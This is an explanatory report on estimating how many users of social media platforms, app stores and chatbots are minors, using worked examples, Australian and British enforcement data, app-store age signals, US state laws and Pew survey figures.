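The effect on the confusion-matrix estimate is easy to calculate. If π is the true share of minors, then

error in the estimate = [π × (change in sensitivity) + (1 − π) × (change in false-alarm rate)] ÷ (original sensitivity − original false-alarm rate)

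On a service with 2.5% minors, suppose the invented model catches 53% of them instead of 63%, perhaps because they are older than the minors in the training data. The estimate falls only to 2.1%. If the model still catches 63% of minors but flags 8% of adults instead of 7%, the estimate rises to 4.2%. This 1.7-point error is much larger than EM's 0.15-point error in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where nothing within the classes had changed.

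Operators can turn the previous section's check on the proportion of accounts scoring 0.5 into a formal test of whether any mixture of the training groups fits the scores. On the student service, a chi-squared test with 10,000 accounts would give a statistic of about 62, far above the 3.84 threshold. With 300 accounts, the test would probably fail to detect that no mixture fits.

Neither this test nor a comparison of cut-offs would detect the rise in false alarms from 7% to 8% if the newly flagged adults would previously have scored 0.1, because a 4.2% share of minors would then fit the scores perfectly. The only direct check is to verify the ages of some of the service's own users and measure the error rates again. Detecting that rise reliably would take roughly 5,000 verified adults. An operator who can verify that many people could instead estimate the share of minors by verifying a random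 sample of accounts.

### A test on age data

These experiments used photographs of objects and places, handwritten digits, medical images, product reviews and various two-class datasets. None used faces of known age or account histories from users of verified age, so the case for applying the methods to age rests on results from other kinds of data. Some of the classes in those data, such as cats and aeroplanes, are much easier to tell apart than 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds.

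A convincing test would need people of verified age from at least two services, or from two countries. Researchers would train and calibrate a model on the first group, then resample its held-out members so that minors made up 0.5%, 1%, 2.5%, 5%, 12% and 40%. This would measure the error in the estimated share when label shift holds. They would then apply the same model to the second group at the same shares, without changing the mix of ages or behaviour among its minors or its adults. The increase in error would show how much the estimates suffer when label shift does not hold.

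The researchers should also vary one thing at a time, such as the proportion of adults under 25, the proportion of minors aged 16 or 17, or the quality of the cameras. They should report how often the 95% intervals contain the true share, how often the fit test flags a bad estimate, and the error for minors alone rather than an average over all classes. A reasonable standard would be an error of at most half a percentage point in 95% of trials when the share is 2.5%, which the audit of 3,700 accounts achieves. If the methods met this standard in the first group but not in the second, operators would need to recalibrate the methods on each service's own users before relying on them.

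## How enforcing an age limit changes the share

A service that finds minors usually removes or restricts their accounts, which changes the share it has estimated. The best evidence comes from Australia, where the law has required certain social media platforms since 10 December 2025 to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. The regulator, eSafety, applies the rule to Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Children can still use some of these platforms without an account, and neither they nor their parents face a penalty.

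### Accounts removed

The platforms told the regulator that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million under-16 accounts by mid-December 2025. By early March 2026 they had blocked over 300,000 more, including some that children had only tried to open, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). Australia has roughly 2.6 million children aged 8 to 15, so the first figure is nearly two accounts per child. eSafety warns that this figure counts accounts rather than users, that many children have several accounts, and that some may have been dormant.

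Meta has published running totals for its two largest platforms. The January and June figures by platform come from Outlook Business, and the December figures come from The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* and IBTimes UK's *Meta Removes 1.5 Million Under-16 Accounts* (2026).

| Removals up to | Instagram | Facebook | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 331,000 | 173,000 | 504,000 |
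| End of June 2026 | 462,000 | 294,000 | 756,000 |
| Early December 2026 | about 1,059,000 | 477,000 | 1,536,000 |

Meta removed most of the accounts in the June total before the law took effect (Meta, 2026). These early removals numbered 504,000, which is also the sum of the 351,000 monthly Instagram users and 153,000 monthly Facebook users in Australia who gave an age of 13 to 15 in 2024. The exact match must be a coincidence, but Meta probably started with children who had declared an age under 16 because they were easy to identify.

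Later removals depended more on inference. According to IBTimes UK, Meta's software scans posts, comments, bios and captions for mentions of birthdays and school grades, and scans photos and videos for visual signs of youth.

By December, Meta had removed far more Instagram accounts than the 599,000 account holders aged 8 to 15 estimated from the 2024 survey. Some under-16s could still have had accounts, because extra accounts and mistaken removals inflate the total, as they probably did for TikTok in 2024.

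### What parents and children reported

eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions* (2026) reports the first survey after the rule began. Between 19 January and 2 February 2026, the regulator surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, using a probability-based online panel. Parents listed the accounts their child had at the time of the survey and, from memory, those the child had before 10 December. The share of children with at least one account fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. About 69% of the children who had an account on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok before 10 December still had it, compared with 64% on Facebook and 49% on YouTube.

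The second survey, reported in eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (July 2026), questioned the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 in November or December 2025 and again in March or April 2026. The proportion who had their own account on a restricted platform and had used that platform in the past four weeks fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The proportion who had used any restricted platform, with or without an account, fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%.

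YouGov surveyed 1,500 Australians aged 13 to 15 for the television programme 7NEWS Spotlight and found that 85% still used social media daily (Greenhalgh, *Majority of teens still using social media despite Federal Government ban*, May 2026). About half said the federal government's ban had changed nothing for them, and 22% said their use had increased.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the 85% includes children who watch YouTube without logging in and covers only the older children. Greenhalgh gives no earlier figure for comparison, so the survey can't show how much daily use changed. The other two surveys are more useful for a system that assesses accounts.

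Those two surveys still disagree about the size of the fall. Account ownership fell by 37% according to parents and by 20% according to children. The difference may be partly because parents know less than they did. eSafety found that, among children who had used social media in the past four weeks, the proportion whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. When parents wrongly believe that the rule worked, their answers overstate the fall. Some children may also have opened new accounts between January and March.

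The children's survey has its own biases. The children were about four months older the second time, and account ownership rises with age, so the proportion with accounts would probably have risen without the rule. But some children may have become less willing to admit to having an account. Neither survey had a comparison group that the rule didn't affect, which makes it hard to judge the law's effect, but an operator only needs to know how many under-16s remain.

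Applying the two measured falls to the 2024 shares gives a rough idea of the new priors:

| Service | Share under 16 in 2024 | After the rule, from children's answers | After the rule, from parents' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 9.3% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| TikTok | 7.2% | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| Instagram | 3.1% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Facebook | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| YouTube | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

The calculation assumes that the number of older users stayed the same and that the shares didn't change between 2024 and the start of the rule. In the children's answers, the falls for Instagram and Facebook were small enough to be due to chance. Even so, an operator who kept using the 2024 figure would overstate the prior, though the error would be much smaller than from assuming that the law had brought it close to zero.

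The priors for Meta's platforms may already be out of date. Both surveys ended by April, and Meta then removed about 780,000 accounts between July and early December, more than in all the months before. The regulator scheduled further waves for June and July and for the end of 2026, but no results from them appear to be public.

Pressure on the platforms grew during those months. In March, the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement by the middle of the year. In October, the communications minister said she expected the cases to go to the Federal Court, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. Parliament had by then doubled the maximum penalty to A$109.2 million. In early December, the regulator had still announced no decision or penalty, according to the Turkish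 news report *Avustralya'daki sosyal medya yasağında ilk yıl! Meta kaç çocuğun hesabını kapattı?*

The share could also rise again if a legal challenge to Australia's under-16 social media ban succeeds, because many children could then return openly. IBTimes Australia's *Australia's High Court Begins Two-Day Hearing on Under-16 Social Media Ban Challenge* describes the case, which Reddit and civil liberties campaigners brought and the court heard in November.

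### The minors who remain

Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts and minors hold 1,000 of them, or 10%. Its model finds 60% of the minors, and the service removes them. That leaves 400 minors among 9,400 accounts, so the share is now 4.3%. If p is the old share and r the proportion of minors removed, then

new share = p(1 − r) ÷ (1 − pr)

The 400 minors who remain differ systematically from the original 1,000. Suppose 600 of the original minors wrote about birthdays and school, and the model caught 90% of them. The other 400 mostly watched videos, and the model caught 15% of them. The service therefore removed 540 minors who wrote and 60 who mostly watched. Those who wrote make up 90% of the removed accounts but only 15% of the minors who are left.

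If the service runs the model again on the same data, it will find none of the remaining minors. If it waits until users have produced a few months of new activity, and the model again catches 90% of the talkative minors and 15% of the quiet ones, it will find 105 of the 400. Its sensitivity has dropped from 60% to 26%, although nobody has changed the model. The table follows three such passes, assuming that nobody joins and that the service removes only minors:

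| Stage | Minors left | True share | Share the operator would expect at a constant 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| After the first pass | 400 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| After the second pass | 295 | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| After the third pass | 246 | 2.7% | 0.7% |

Removals drop from 600 to 105 and then to 49. The true share of minors is almost four times the expected share, but an operator could easily conclude from the drop that hardly any minors are left.

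The posterior will still be wrong if the operator updates only the prior. Suppose the model also flags 5% of adults on each pass, and those adults prove their age and stay. In the first pass, 57% of flagged users are minors. An operator who then lowers the prior to 4.3% but keeps the old sensitivity would expect 35% of users flagged in the second pass to be minors, but the true figure is 19%.

The score-based methods fail for the same reason. The remaining minors no longer resemble those in the training data, so the label shift assumption doesn't hold. With the old error rates, the confusion-matrix method would put the share after the first removal at 1.6% instead of 4.3%. Retraining the model on the removed accounts would help little, since nine in ten of them belonged to the kind of minor it already catches.

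No published data show whether the sensitivity of any platform's model fell like this in Australia. The reasons children gave for still having an account are consistent with such a fall. Half (50.2%) told eSafety that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said that an age check had got their age wrong. However, a model may never have assessed some of the children who were not asked. eSafety reported in March that some platforms had chosen not to use age inference for the new rule and that others were still introducing it.

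Some deployed models seemed to take months to flag an account with high confidence. On platforms that use them, the remaining minors will include many with new accounts, who have left little evidence of their age.

### Declared ages after the rule

Before the rule, declared ages at least gave a low estimate of the share. A platform that complies removes everyone who declares an age under 16, so the declared share falls to zero. The correction for false ages then stops working, as it does at a limit of 13.

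An age limit also gives children a new reason to lie about their age. In the evaluation, 37.1% of the children who still had an account said one reason they had kept it was that it listed their age as 16 or above. Compliance was patchy, so a few accounts with honest ages stayed active. One parent told eSafety that her child's accounts were still active under a real date of birth. But an operator can't estimate the share of minors from the few honest accounts it failed to remove.

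Some false ages now look verified. Before the rule took effect, at least one platform invited users who had declared an age under 16 to take an age check in case they had entered their age wrongly. eSafety points out that facial age estimation makes more errors near the limit, so many 14- and 15-year-olds who accepted would probably have passed as 16.

Repeated attempts make a minor more likely to pass an age check wrongly. Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts, although good practice is no more than five. If a check wrongly passed a 15-year-old 20% of the time and each attempt were independent, 67% of 15-year-olds would pass within five attempts and 89% within ten. The real increase would be smaller, because a person's attempts all use the same face and so aren't independent.

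These errors can spread into the model. If developers treat everyone who passed a check as 16 or over, they will train it on 14-year-olds labelled as older users. When they test it, they will count correct flags on such children as false alarms.

The rule could also affect estimates for an age limit of 18. Before the rule, a 13-year-old could join most of these platforms with a true birth date. One who now claims to be 16 will be recorded as 18 when they are really 15, so the proportion of minors among declared adults may rise over the next few years.

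### Britain, where adults left too

In the Australian calculation, only minors leave. British experience since July 2025 suggests that this can be unrealistic. Traffic to many pornography sites with new age checks fell sharply, and the lost visitors almost certainly included many adults.

Suppose a service has 10,000 users, 10% of them minors, and age checks keep out 60% of the minors. The share of minors falls to 4.3% if no adults leave, but only to 6.9% if 40% of adults leave too. If adults leave at the same rate as minors, the share stays at 10%. The checks also change the share on the sites these users move to. If the 600 minors and 3,600 adults who leave in the 40% case all go to a site without checks that had 2,000 users, 10% of them minors, the share there rises to 12.9% solely because of the checks elsewhere.

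Traffic figures can't show which of these happened, because they rarely include reliable ages. They also miscount visitors who use a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a British visitor appear to be abroad. In Australia, 7.4% of the children who still had an account said a VPN had helped them get around a restriction.

The British evidence on circumvention is limited. Teenagers' continued visits to dating apps suggest that some minors got past the checks, but the sample was small. Ofcom's later finding that age-inference models may have missed many children also suggests this. Ofcom has also ended its survey of false adult ages, so Britain has no series comparable to the Australian evaluation.

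### When to estimate the share again

When minors are a small part of a service's users, removing a given fraction of them lowers their share by about the same fraction. An estimate of that share with a margin of error of a fifth of its value is therefore out of date once the service has removed about a fifth of its minors and no others have replaced them. This took about four months on Snapchat, according to the children's answers.

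Besides estimating the share on a fixed timetable, a service should estimate it again after it changes its model or cut-off, adds a check at sign-up, or becomes subject to a new legal limit. Even without such a change, the share of users under a limit of 16 can change substantially within a year, because every undetected 15-year-old turns 16 and younger children open accounts.

The new estimate has to come from data that the enforcement system didn't select. The best source is a random audit that includes accounts the model has cleared and accounts whose holders have already passed an age check. Auditors should use a different method from the original one, because a face scan that estimated a 15-year-old's age as 17 will probably make the same error again.

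Audits need larger samples as enforcement reduces the share of minors. To estimate the share with a margin of error of a fifth of its value, the service in the example would need to check about 860 accounts at the start, 2,100 after the first pass and 3,500 after the third. Each audit would find roughly 90 minors. They are also the right people for remeasuring the model's sensitivity, though a sample that small gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points when the sensitivity is 26%.

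Large platforms can compare the result with a repeated survey of children. The Australian evaluation provides a rough outside measure of detection as well as of account ownership. Of the children who had an account before the rule, 34.7% said a platform had since shut one down because of the rule. That figure combines ten platforms and includes children who had declared their real age, so it is weak evidence about any one model. A survey that asked about each platform separately, and about the age on the account before the rule, would show how many of the children who had lied about their age each platform caught.

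## The prior in app stores

Nearly everyone with a smartphone has an account with an app store, usually Apple's App Store or Google Play. The share of minors among a store's accounts should therefore be close to their share among smartphone owners. Each app attracts a different subset of those people, so the share of minors among its users can be far higher or lower.

### From the store to the app

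If a download rate is the proportion of accounts that download an app, then

app's share of minors = store's share of minors × (minors' download rate ÷ overall download rate)

This is Bayes' rule with the download as the evidence. The overall rate is the average of the minors' and adults' rates, weighted by how many accounts each group holds. Here are two invented apps in a store where minors hold 12% of accounts:

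| | Bank app | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Minors who download it | 2% | 40% |
| Adults who download it | 30% | 5% |
| Overall download rate | 26.6% | 9.2% |
| Share of minors among downloaders | 0.9% | 52% |
| Chance that a flagged user is a minor (likelihood ratio of 16) | 13% | 95% |

A developer who used the store's 12% for the bank app would overstate the prior about thirteenfold. For the game, 12% would be less than a quarter of the right figure.

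A store that knows its customers' ages can count the minors who downloaded each app, so it doesn't need the formula. The formula is more useful to outsiders and to developers preparing a launch, who could use download rates from a similar app. They would still have to allow for people who download an app and stop using it. If half the minors but a quarter of the adults still play the game after a month, minors make up 69% of the remaining players. A preinstalled app has no download rate, so its share of minors depends on who opens it.

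Store rules also change download rates. According to PPC Land's *Declared Age Range*, a trade-press guide, in February 2026 Apple began blocking accounts it had not confirmed as adult from downloading 18+ apps in Australia, Brazil and Singapore. Minors' download rate for those apps on their own accounts should now be close to zero there. But the block depends on the app's rating, and PPC Land cites research that found 60% of 4,346 AI companion apps had ratings that made them accessible to minors.

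### Children on their parents' accounts

The store's share can come from a survey, in the same way as the share for a single service. The survey has to distinguish children who have their own store account from those who use someone else's. Take an invented country of 10,000 people:

| Age | People | Have their own store account | Use only someone else's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 900 | 90 | 450 |
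| 8 to 12 | 600 | 300 | 240 |
| 13 to 17 | 600 | 570 | 0 |
| 18 and over | 7,900 | 7,110 | 0 |

Minors hold 12% of the accounts but are 19% of the people who use the store's apps. The gap is wider for an app that children like. At the game's download rates, 384 minors and 356 adults download it on their own accounts to play. If the 690 children without an account are as likely to play it as minors with one, another 276 play it on an adult's account. Minors are then 65% of the players, but only 38% according to the store's records. Children play 44% of the copies on adults' accounts, assuming that no adult plays the game and also has a child who plays it on their account.

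Existing surveys of social media use can't replace those invented figures. The Australian survey found that many children use a parent's account, but those were social media accounts, not store accounts. A child can use a parent's TikTok account on their own phone, or their own TikTok account on a parent's tablet. The Danish survey covered only smartphone owners, so it can't be used to estimate how many children lack a phone. A survey designed for this purpose would record, for each child, whose device they use, whose store account is on it and what birth date that account has.

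Ofcom has to report by January 2027 on children's use of app stores, including how well the stores' own age checks work. That report could fill part of the gap for Britain.

Even if every child had their own account, a count of child accounts from a store's records would miss some children whose accounts list the wrong age. In 2025, Apple said it would let parents correct the age on a child's account, according to 9to5Mac. Correcting the age of a child under 13 converts the account to a Child Account, Apple's type of account for younger children, so a count of Child Accounts leaves the child out until a parent makes the correction.

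### How the age signals work

Apple's Declared Age Range and Google's Play Age Signals interfaces let an app request a user's age range without receiving a birth date.

With Apple's age-range feature, an app names up to three ages. An app that names 13, 15 and 18 is told whether the user is under 13, 13 to 14, 15 to 17, or 18 and over. The range comes from the birth date on the Apple Account, according to Apple's *Age Range for Apps & Privacy*. Adults, and teenagers outside a family group, control their own sharing. For a child or teenager in a family group, a parent or guardian confirms the age and chooses whether to share it always, never or only after asking. If nobody has set up the feature or the user declines, the app is told so and receives no age range.

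Apple's developer page *AgeRangeService* describes the result as the age range of the person signed in to iCloud on the device, so a child playing on a parent's tablet will appear as an adult.

Google's default ranges are 0 to 12, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 and over, although developers can set up to three minimum ages of their own. Google's *Understand age signals responses* lists four sources for the age:

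- Tier A: the user provided it, and Google may or may not have confirmed it.
- Tier B: a parent or guardian manages it.
- Tier C: Google assessed it from a credit card, email address, selfie, government ID or tax ID.
- Tier D: Google checked it with a government ID and a selfie together, or with a digital ID.

Apps receive tiers C and D only where the law requires age verification. Elsewhere, an adult who has proved their age with a digital ID and chooses to share their age appears as tier A, the same as someone who typed in a birth date. An app can't tell the two apart, so it has to use one prior for both. If the user doesn't share their age, or still has to verify it, Google returns empty values for the range and its source.

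Apple also reports how the account's age was set. From iOS 26.5, the possible values are self-declared, guardian-declared and confirmed, according to *Apple iOS confirmed declaration type*, a notice from the age-verification company k-ID. "Confirmed" covers methods such as a credit card or government ID. A parent's declaration may be more reliable than a teenager's, but a parent who helped a child get round an age limit on social media could also declare a false age to Apple.

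The ranges can also be out of date. PPC Land explains that when a user moves into a higher range, Apple keeps returning the old one until the anniversary of the original declaration, so that an app can't work out a birthday by asking repeatedly. If birthdays and anniversaries are unrelated, the average delay is six months, and about a quarter of long-standing users in a 16-to-17 range would be 18. The actual proportion is probably lower, because users can update the range themselves. Google updates its range two to eight weeks after a birthday, so the proportion there would be about 5%. At an age limit of 18, these delays make some adults look like minors but don't make minors look like adults.

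### A separate prior for each answer

An app that receives these signals should stop using a single prior. Suppose it has 10,000 users, of whom 12% are minors, and they answer as follows:

| Answer | Minors | Adults | Share of minors | Chance that a flagged user is a minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 350 | 50 | 88% | 99% |
| 18 or over, confirmed | 10 | 1,990 | 0.5% | 7% |
| 18 or over, self-declared | 240 | 4,760 | 4.8% | 45% |
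| Not shared | 600 | 2,000 | 23% | 83% |

The numbers are invented, and the last column again uses a check with a likelihood ratio of 16. The overall prior of 12% would be wrong for every row.

In this example, the users who don't share are about twice as likely to be minors as users in general. A real app could find the opposite, because adults have their own reasons to refuse, such as a dislike of giving out personal information. The result depends largely on how the app treats users who refuse. If it gives them the adult version, a 15-year-old has good reason to decline. If it gives them the children's version, adults have good reason to share, so fewer of them will refuse. An app that changes this policy therefore has to estimate the prior again.

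"Not shared" may also combine people with little in common. Apple's signal requires a 2025 or later version of the operating system, so some users are in this group because they have not updated their phones. If children often inherit old phones, many of these users could be minors who never refused to share. Apple distinguishes a refusal from an unavailable feature, and an app with enough users could give each its own prior.

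The best way to measure these priors is to check the ages of a random sample of users from each answer group. In the example, a margin of error equal to a fifth of the share of minors would require about 320 checks among users who didn't share their age and 1,900 among self-declared adults. It would require about 19,000 among confirmed adults, but a service might reasonably decide not to run age inference on them.

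### What the state laws change

Several American states have passed laws that require sharing. Texas's App Store Accountability Act (SB 2420) is the furthest along. It requires stores to use "commercially reasonable" methods to place each new account holder in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Mondaq's *Back On The App-eal* explains that a store must also link a minor's account to a parent's and get the parent's consent for every download.

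Federal judge Robert Pitman blocked the law in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect. He compared it to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door, according to Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas*. On 4 June 2026, the Fifth Circuit appeals court suspended his order while the case continues. The judges reasoned in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026) that app listings propose commercial transactions, which states can regulate more freely than other speech. The Supreme Court let the law stay in effect (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). There appears to be no final ruling on the appeal yet.

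Some of the data might remain available even if the challengers eventually win. The Fifth Circuit indicated that any injunction should protect only the student plaintiffs and identified members of the trade association that sued, so Texas could still enforce the law against other companies.

The Texas data currently cover only new accounts. Apple applies the rules to accounts created from 4 June 2026 and always shares their age range with developers. Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)* gives a starting date of 28 May. People opening their first store account are probably younger than existing users. If a third of new accounts belonged to minors, an app that applied that share to all its Texan users could overstate its prior several times over. The data on new accounts may also be incomplete, because PPC Land notes that developers on Apple's forums have reported that some Texan users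 could still decline to share their age range.

The consent rule changes the share of minors as well as the data. If it halved the minors' download rate for the invented game from 40% to 20%, the share of downloads made from minors' own accounts would fall from 52% to 35%. Some of the minors who no longer downloaded the game would probably play on a parent's account, where the store would count them as adults.

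Utah and Louisiana have laws similar to Texas's, with the same four age groups, but both take effect in 2027, according to The Legal 500's *The Reach Of State App Store Accountability Laws Expands In 2027* (2026). Louisiana repealed its original law and passed a new version, which takes effect on 1 July 2027 (Alston & Bird, *Louisiana delays app store accountability effective date to July 2027*). Utah delayed its obligations for developers in March 2026. By then, Apple had announced that it would provide age categories for new Utah accounts from 6 May 2026, so some data could be available before developers are required to use it.

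California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires operating system providers to collect an age when someone sets up an account. Developers must request the resulting age group when a user downloads and opens an app. PPC Land describes this age as self-declared, and the law doesn't require parental consent for downloads. The law should therefore provide ages for many more users than a voluntary system would, but those ages will have the same weakness as the birth dates users declare to social media services.

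A California developer must treat the signal as the main evidence of age unless the developer has "clear and convincing" information of its own that the user's age is different. Age inference could have difficulty meeting that standard. If a court took the phrase to mean a probability of 75%, a flag on a self-declared adult in the example above would need a likelihood ratio of about 60, but the invented check has a ratio of 16.

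Developers may not be allowed to use all this information to estimate a prior. The Legal 500 says that the Texas, Utah and Louisiana laws restrict age data from the stores to compliance purposes, and according to Mondaq, Texas also requires developers to delete the data after verification. Counting users in each age group to set up a legally required check might be acceptable, but using the same data to train a general age model looks riskier. In California, receiving the signal also counts as actual knowledge of the user's age range, which can trigger duties under COPPA, so a developer outside these states may prefer not to request the signal.

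### The dispute over who should check

Meta and other social media companies have supported laws that put age checks in app stores. The practical argument is that people would prove their age once instead of in every app. Biometric Update's *Apple, Google lobby lawmakers to remove liability from draft online safety bills* cites a Politico investigation in which advocates for the laws said Meta also supports them because they move liability away from the platforms.

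Apple objects that only a fraction of apps need to know a user's age, while a check at the store would make everybody hand over sensitive information, even to download a weather app. MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls Child Account Setup and Adds New Age Assurance Features* (2025) quotes the company as saying that many American children have no government ID, so their parents would have to supply further documents. Google's Kate Charlet has argued that sending children's age data to every developer that asks multiplies the risk. The students who sued Texas object that the law denies them access to information.

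The privacy objections are reasonable, but Apple and Google also have liability to avoid. Biometric Update reports that they have urged states to adopt an alternative bill that would rule out private lawsuits and leave enforcement to attorneys general.

A check at the store would help in estimating the share of minors because it would classify minors and adults the same way across thousands of apps. It would still identify the account holder rather than the person holding the phone, so a service with many shared devices would need to look at behaviour too. The signals also don't cover mobile websites, so a service with both an app and a website would need a separate prior for the website. A child whose parent refused the download could open the site in a browser.

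## The prior in chatbots

Many people use chatbots in a browser, where no app store passes on an age range. A chatbot company therefore has to estimate the share of minors from its own records or from surveys. Outsiders have only the surveys and a few figures reported in the press.

### An estimate for the United States

The Pew Research Center has asked both American teenagers and American adults about chatbots, so the two halves of the calculation come from the same pollster. In September and October 2025, 64% of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they used chatbots, according to Faverio and Sidoti (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) gives the adult figures for the following February: 24% used one daily and 25% less often, or 49% in all. The country has roughly 21.5 million people aged 13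 to 17 and 267 million adults, so:

- teenage users = 21.5 million × 64% = 13.8 million
- adult users = 267 million × 49% = 130.8 million
- share of minors = 13.8 ÷ (13.8 + 130.8) = 9.5%

The same steps work for daily use and for single chatbots, with the adult rates from Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026):

| Chatbot | Teenagers who use it | Adults who use it | Teenage users | Adult users | Share aged 13 to 17 |
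|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 64% | 49% | 13.8 million | 130.8 million | 9.5% |
| Any, daily | 28% | 24% | 6.0 million | 64.1 million | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT | 59% | 44% | 12.7 million | 117.5 million | 9.7% |
| Gemini | 23% | 24% | 4.9 million | 64.1 million | 7.2% |
| Meta AI | 20% | 14% | 4.3 million | 37.4 million | 10.3% |
| Copilot | 14% | 17% | 3.0 million | 45.4 million | 6.2% |
| Claude | 3% | 6% | 0.6 million | 16.0 million | 3.9% |
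| Character.AI | 9% | 3% | 1.9 million | 8.0 million | 19% |

Sampling error in the teenage survey hardly matters for the first row. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which moves the share only between 9.2% and 9.9%. Leaving out under-13s matters much more. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) cites a survey in which 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot. If the children were American, that is about 25.5 million out of 38 million, and the share of minors rises to 16%.

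That is probably too high. Combined with Pew's figures, it would mean 71% of 9- to 12-year-olds used chatbots, a higher rate than among teenagers. "Have used" presumably includes children who tried a chatbot once. If under-13s used them at half the teenage rate, the share would be about 13%. These surveys can't narrow the range further than 9% to 16%, and the lower half seems more likely. Across the full range, a flag from the hypothetical check in the first section would be right about 60% to 75% of the time.

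British figures supply only the numerator, which is use by minors. Ofcom found that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use AI, including 66% of 16- and 17-year-olds, according to Turner's *Ofcom Report Highlights AI, Harmful Content and Child Screen Use*. "AI" could cover image generators and other tools as well as chatbots, so these rates can't simply replace Pew's in the calculation. Using them would also require an adult survey with the same wording.

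The ages of a chatbot's adult users affect how hard it is to identify the minors. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) reports daily use by 31% of 18- to 29-year-olds, 34% of people aged 30 to 49 and 7% of those aged 65 and over. About 54 million Americans are 18 to 29, which gives 16.7 million daily users in that group, compared with 6.0 million daily users aged 13 to 17. If a model could reliably recognise everyone aged 30 or over, minors would make up about 26% of the remaining daily users, three times their share of all daily users.

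Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that use among people in their 30s and 40s has risen steeply and is now level with use among younger adults. If adult use keeps growing faster than teenage use, the share of minors will fall even while the number of minors rises.

### Assistants, companions and school products

Minors make up about twice as large a share of users on Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, as on a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The estimate is rough because Pew publishes whole percentages, so the 3% it reports for adults could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%. Rounding alone means that minors could be anywhere from 16% to 23% of Character.AI's users.

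The 19% also describes an earlier period, because Pew surveyed the teenagers before Character.AI restricted its under-18 users. A current prior would have to count the minors who stayed by claiming to be adults, and none of the surveys cited here measures them. There also appears to be no independently checked company count to compare with the 19%. A count based on declared ages would probably be too low, for the same reasons as on social media.

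People also have companion-style conversations with general assistants, and the share of minors in those conversations can differ from their share of the service's users. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 57% of American teenagers had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 12% for emotional support. That 12% is nearly a fifth of the teenagers who use chatbots. If a tenth of adult users also sought emotional support, minors would be about 17% of the people seeking it on a service where they were 10% of all users. A system that runs a stricter check on such conversations should use the 17% as its prior.

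The numerator can vary greatly with the definition of companionship. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) claims that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, including emotional support and mental health conversations. In Britain, Ofcom found that 11% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI as someone to talk to or as a friend. Lower figures like Ofcom's are more useful for a companion service, since a teenager who once asked for advice about a friend is unlikely to behave like a regular user of role-play characters.

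A school product is at the other extreme. If a school gives accounts to 100 staff and 1,000 pupils, 60 of whom are already 18, minors hold 85% of the accounts. With the invented check, even an unflagged user would have a 55% chance of being a minor. But the school knows everyone's date of birth, so it has little reason to infer ages. The prior also depends on who gets the accounts. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teachers serves educators and school districts, and should have hardly any minors if only staff use it.

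### Terms, hours and signed-out users

Since many teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork, the share of minors probably falls in the holidays. No public survey appears to have measured this. If 40% of the teenagers on a service with 10% minors stopped using it over the summer and all the adults stayed, the share would fall to 6.3%, then return to 10% in the autumn. An operator who saw flags rise in September might wrongly conclude that the model had changed. Pew's survey of teenagers took place in term time, so its figures may be too high for July.

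If the system judges sessions, the share of minors also varies over the day. Suppose minors account for 10% of sessions overall, and a minor's session is twice as likely as an adult's to take place at four in the afternoon. The prior at that hour is then 18%. An operator can use either this adjusted prior or a model that takes the hour into account, but not both. Using both would count the hour twice and raise the figure to 31% before any other evidence is considered.

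Surveys can include people who use a chatbot without signing in, but a company's account data leaves them out. A teenager who asks ChatGPT a question without logging in may well tell Pew that they use it, but there is no account history from which to infer their age. Suppose 30% of a service's minor users and 10% of its adult users never sign in. If minors are 10% of all users, they are about 8% of account holders and 25% of signed-out users. The real difference could go the other way, as with the age signals in app stores.

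### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four of the signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day its holder is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the stated age. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. The prediction can change as evidence builds, so an account that starts with the adult version may move to the teenage one later.

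Since August, that version has been called ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users get it automatically if they give an age of 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. It reduces exposure to sexual and violent content, encourages users to work through homework instead of copying answers, and lets parents link their account to a teenager's. The rollout covers free and paid personal plans. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) gave 8 September as the expected date for full availability in Australia.

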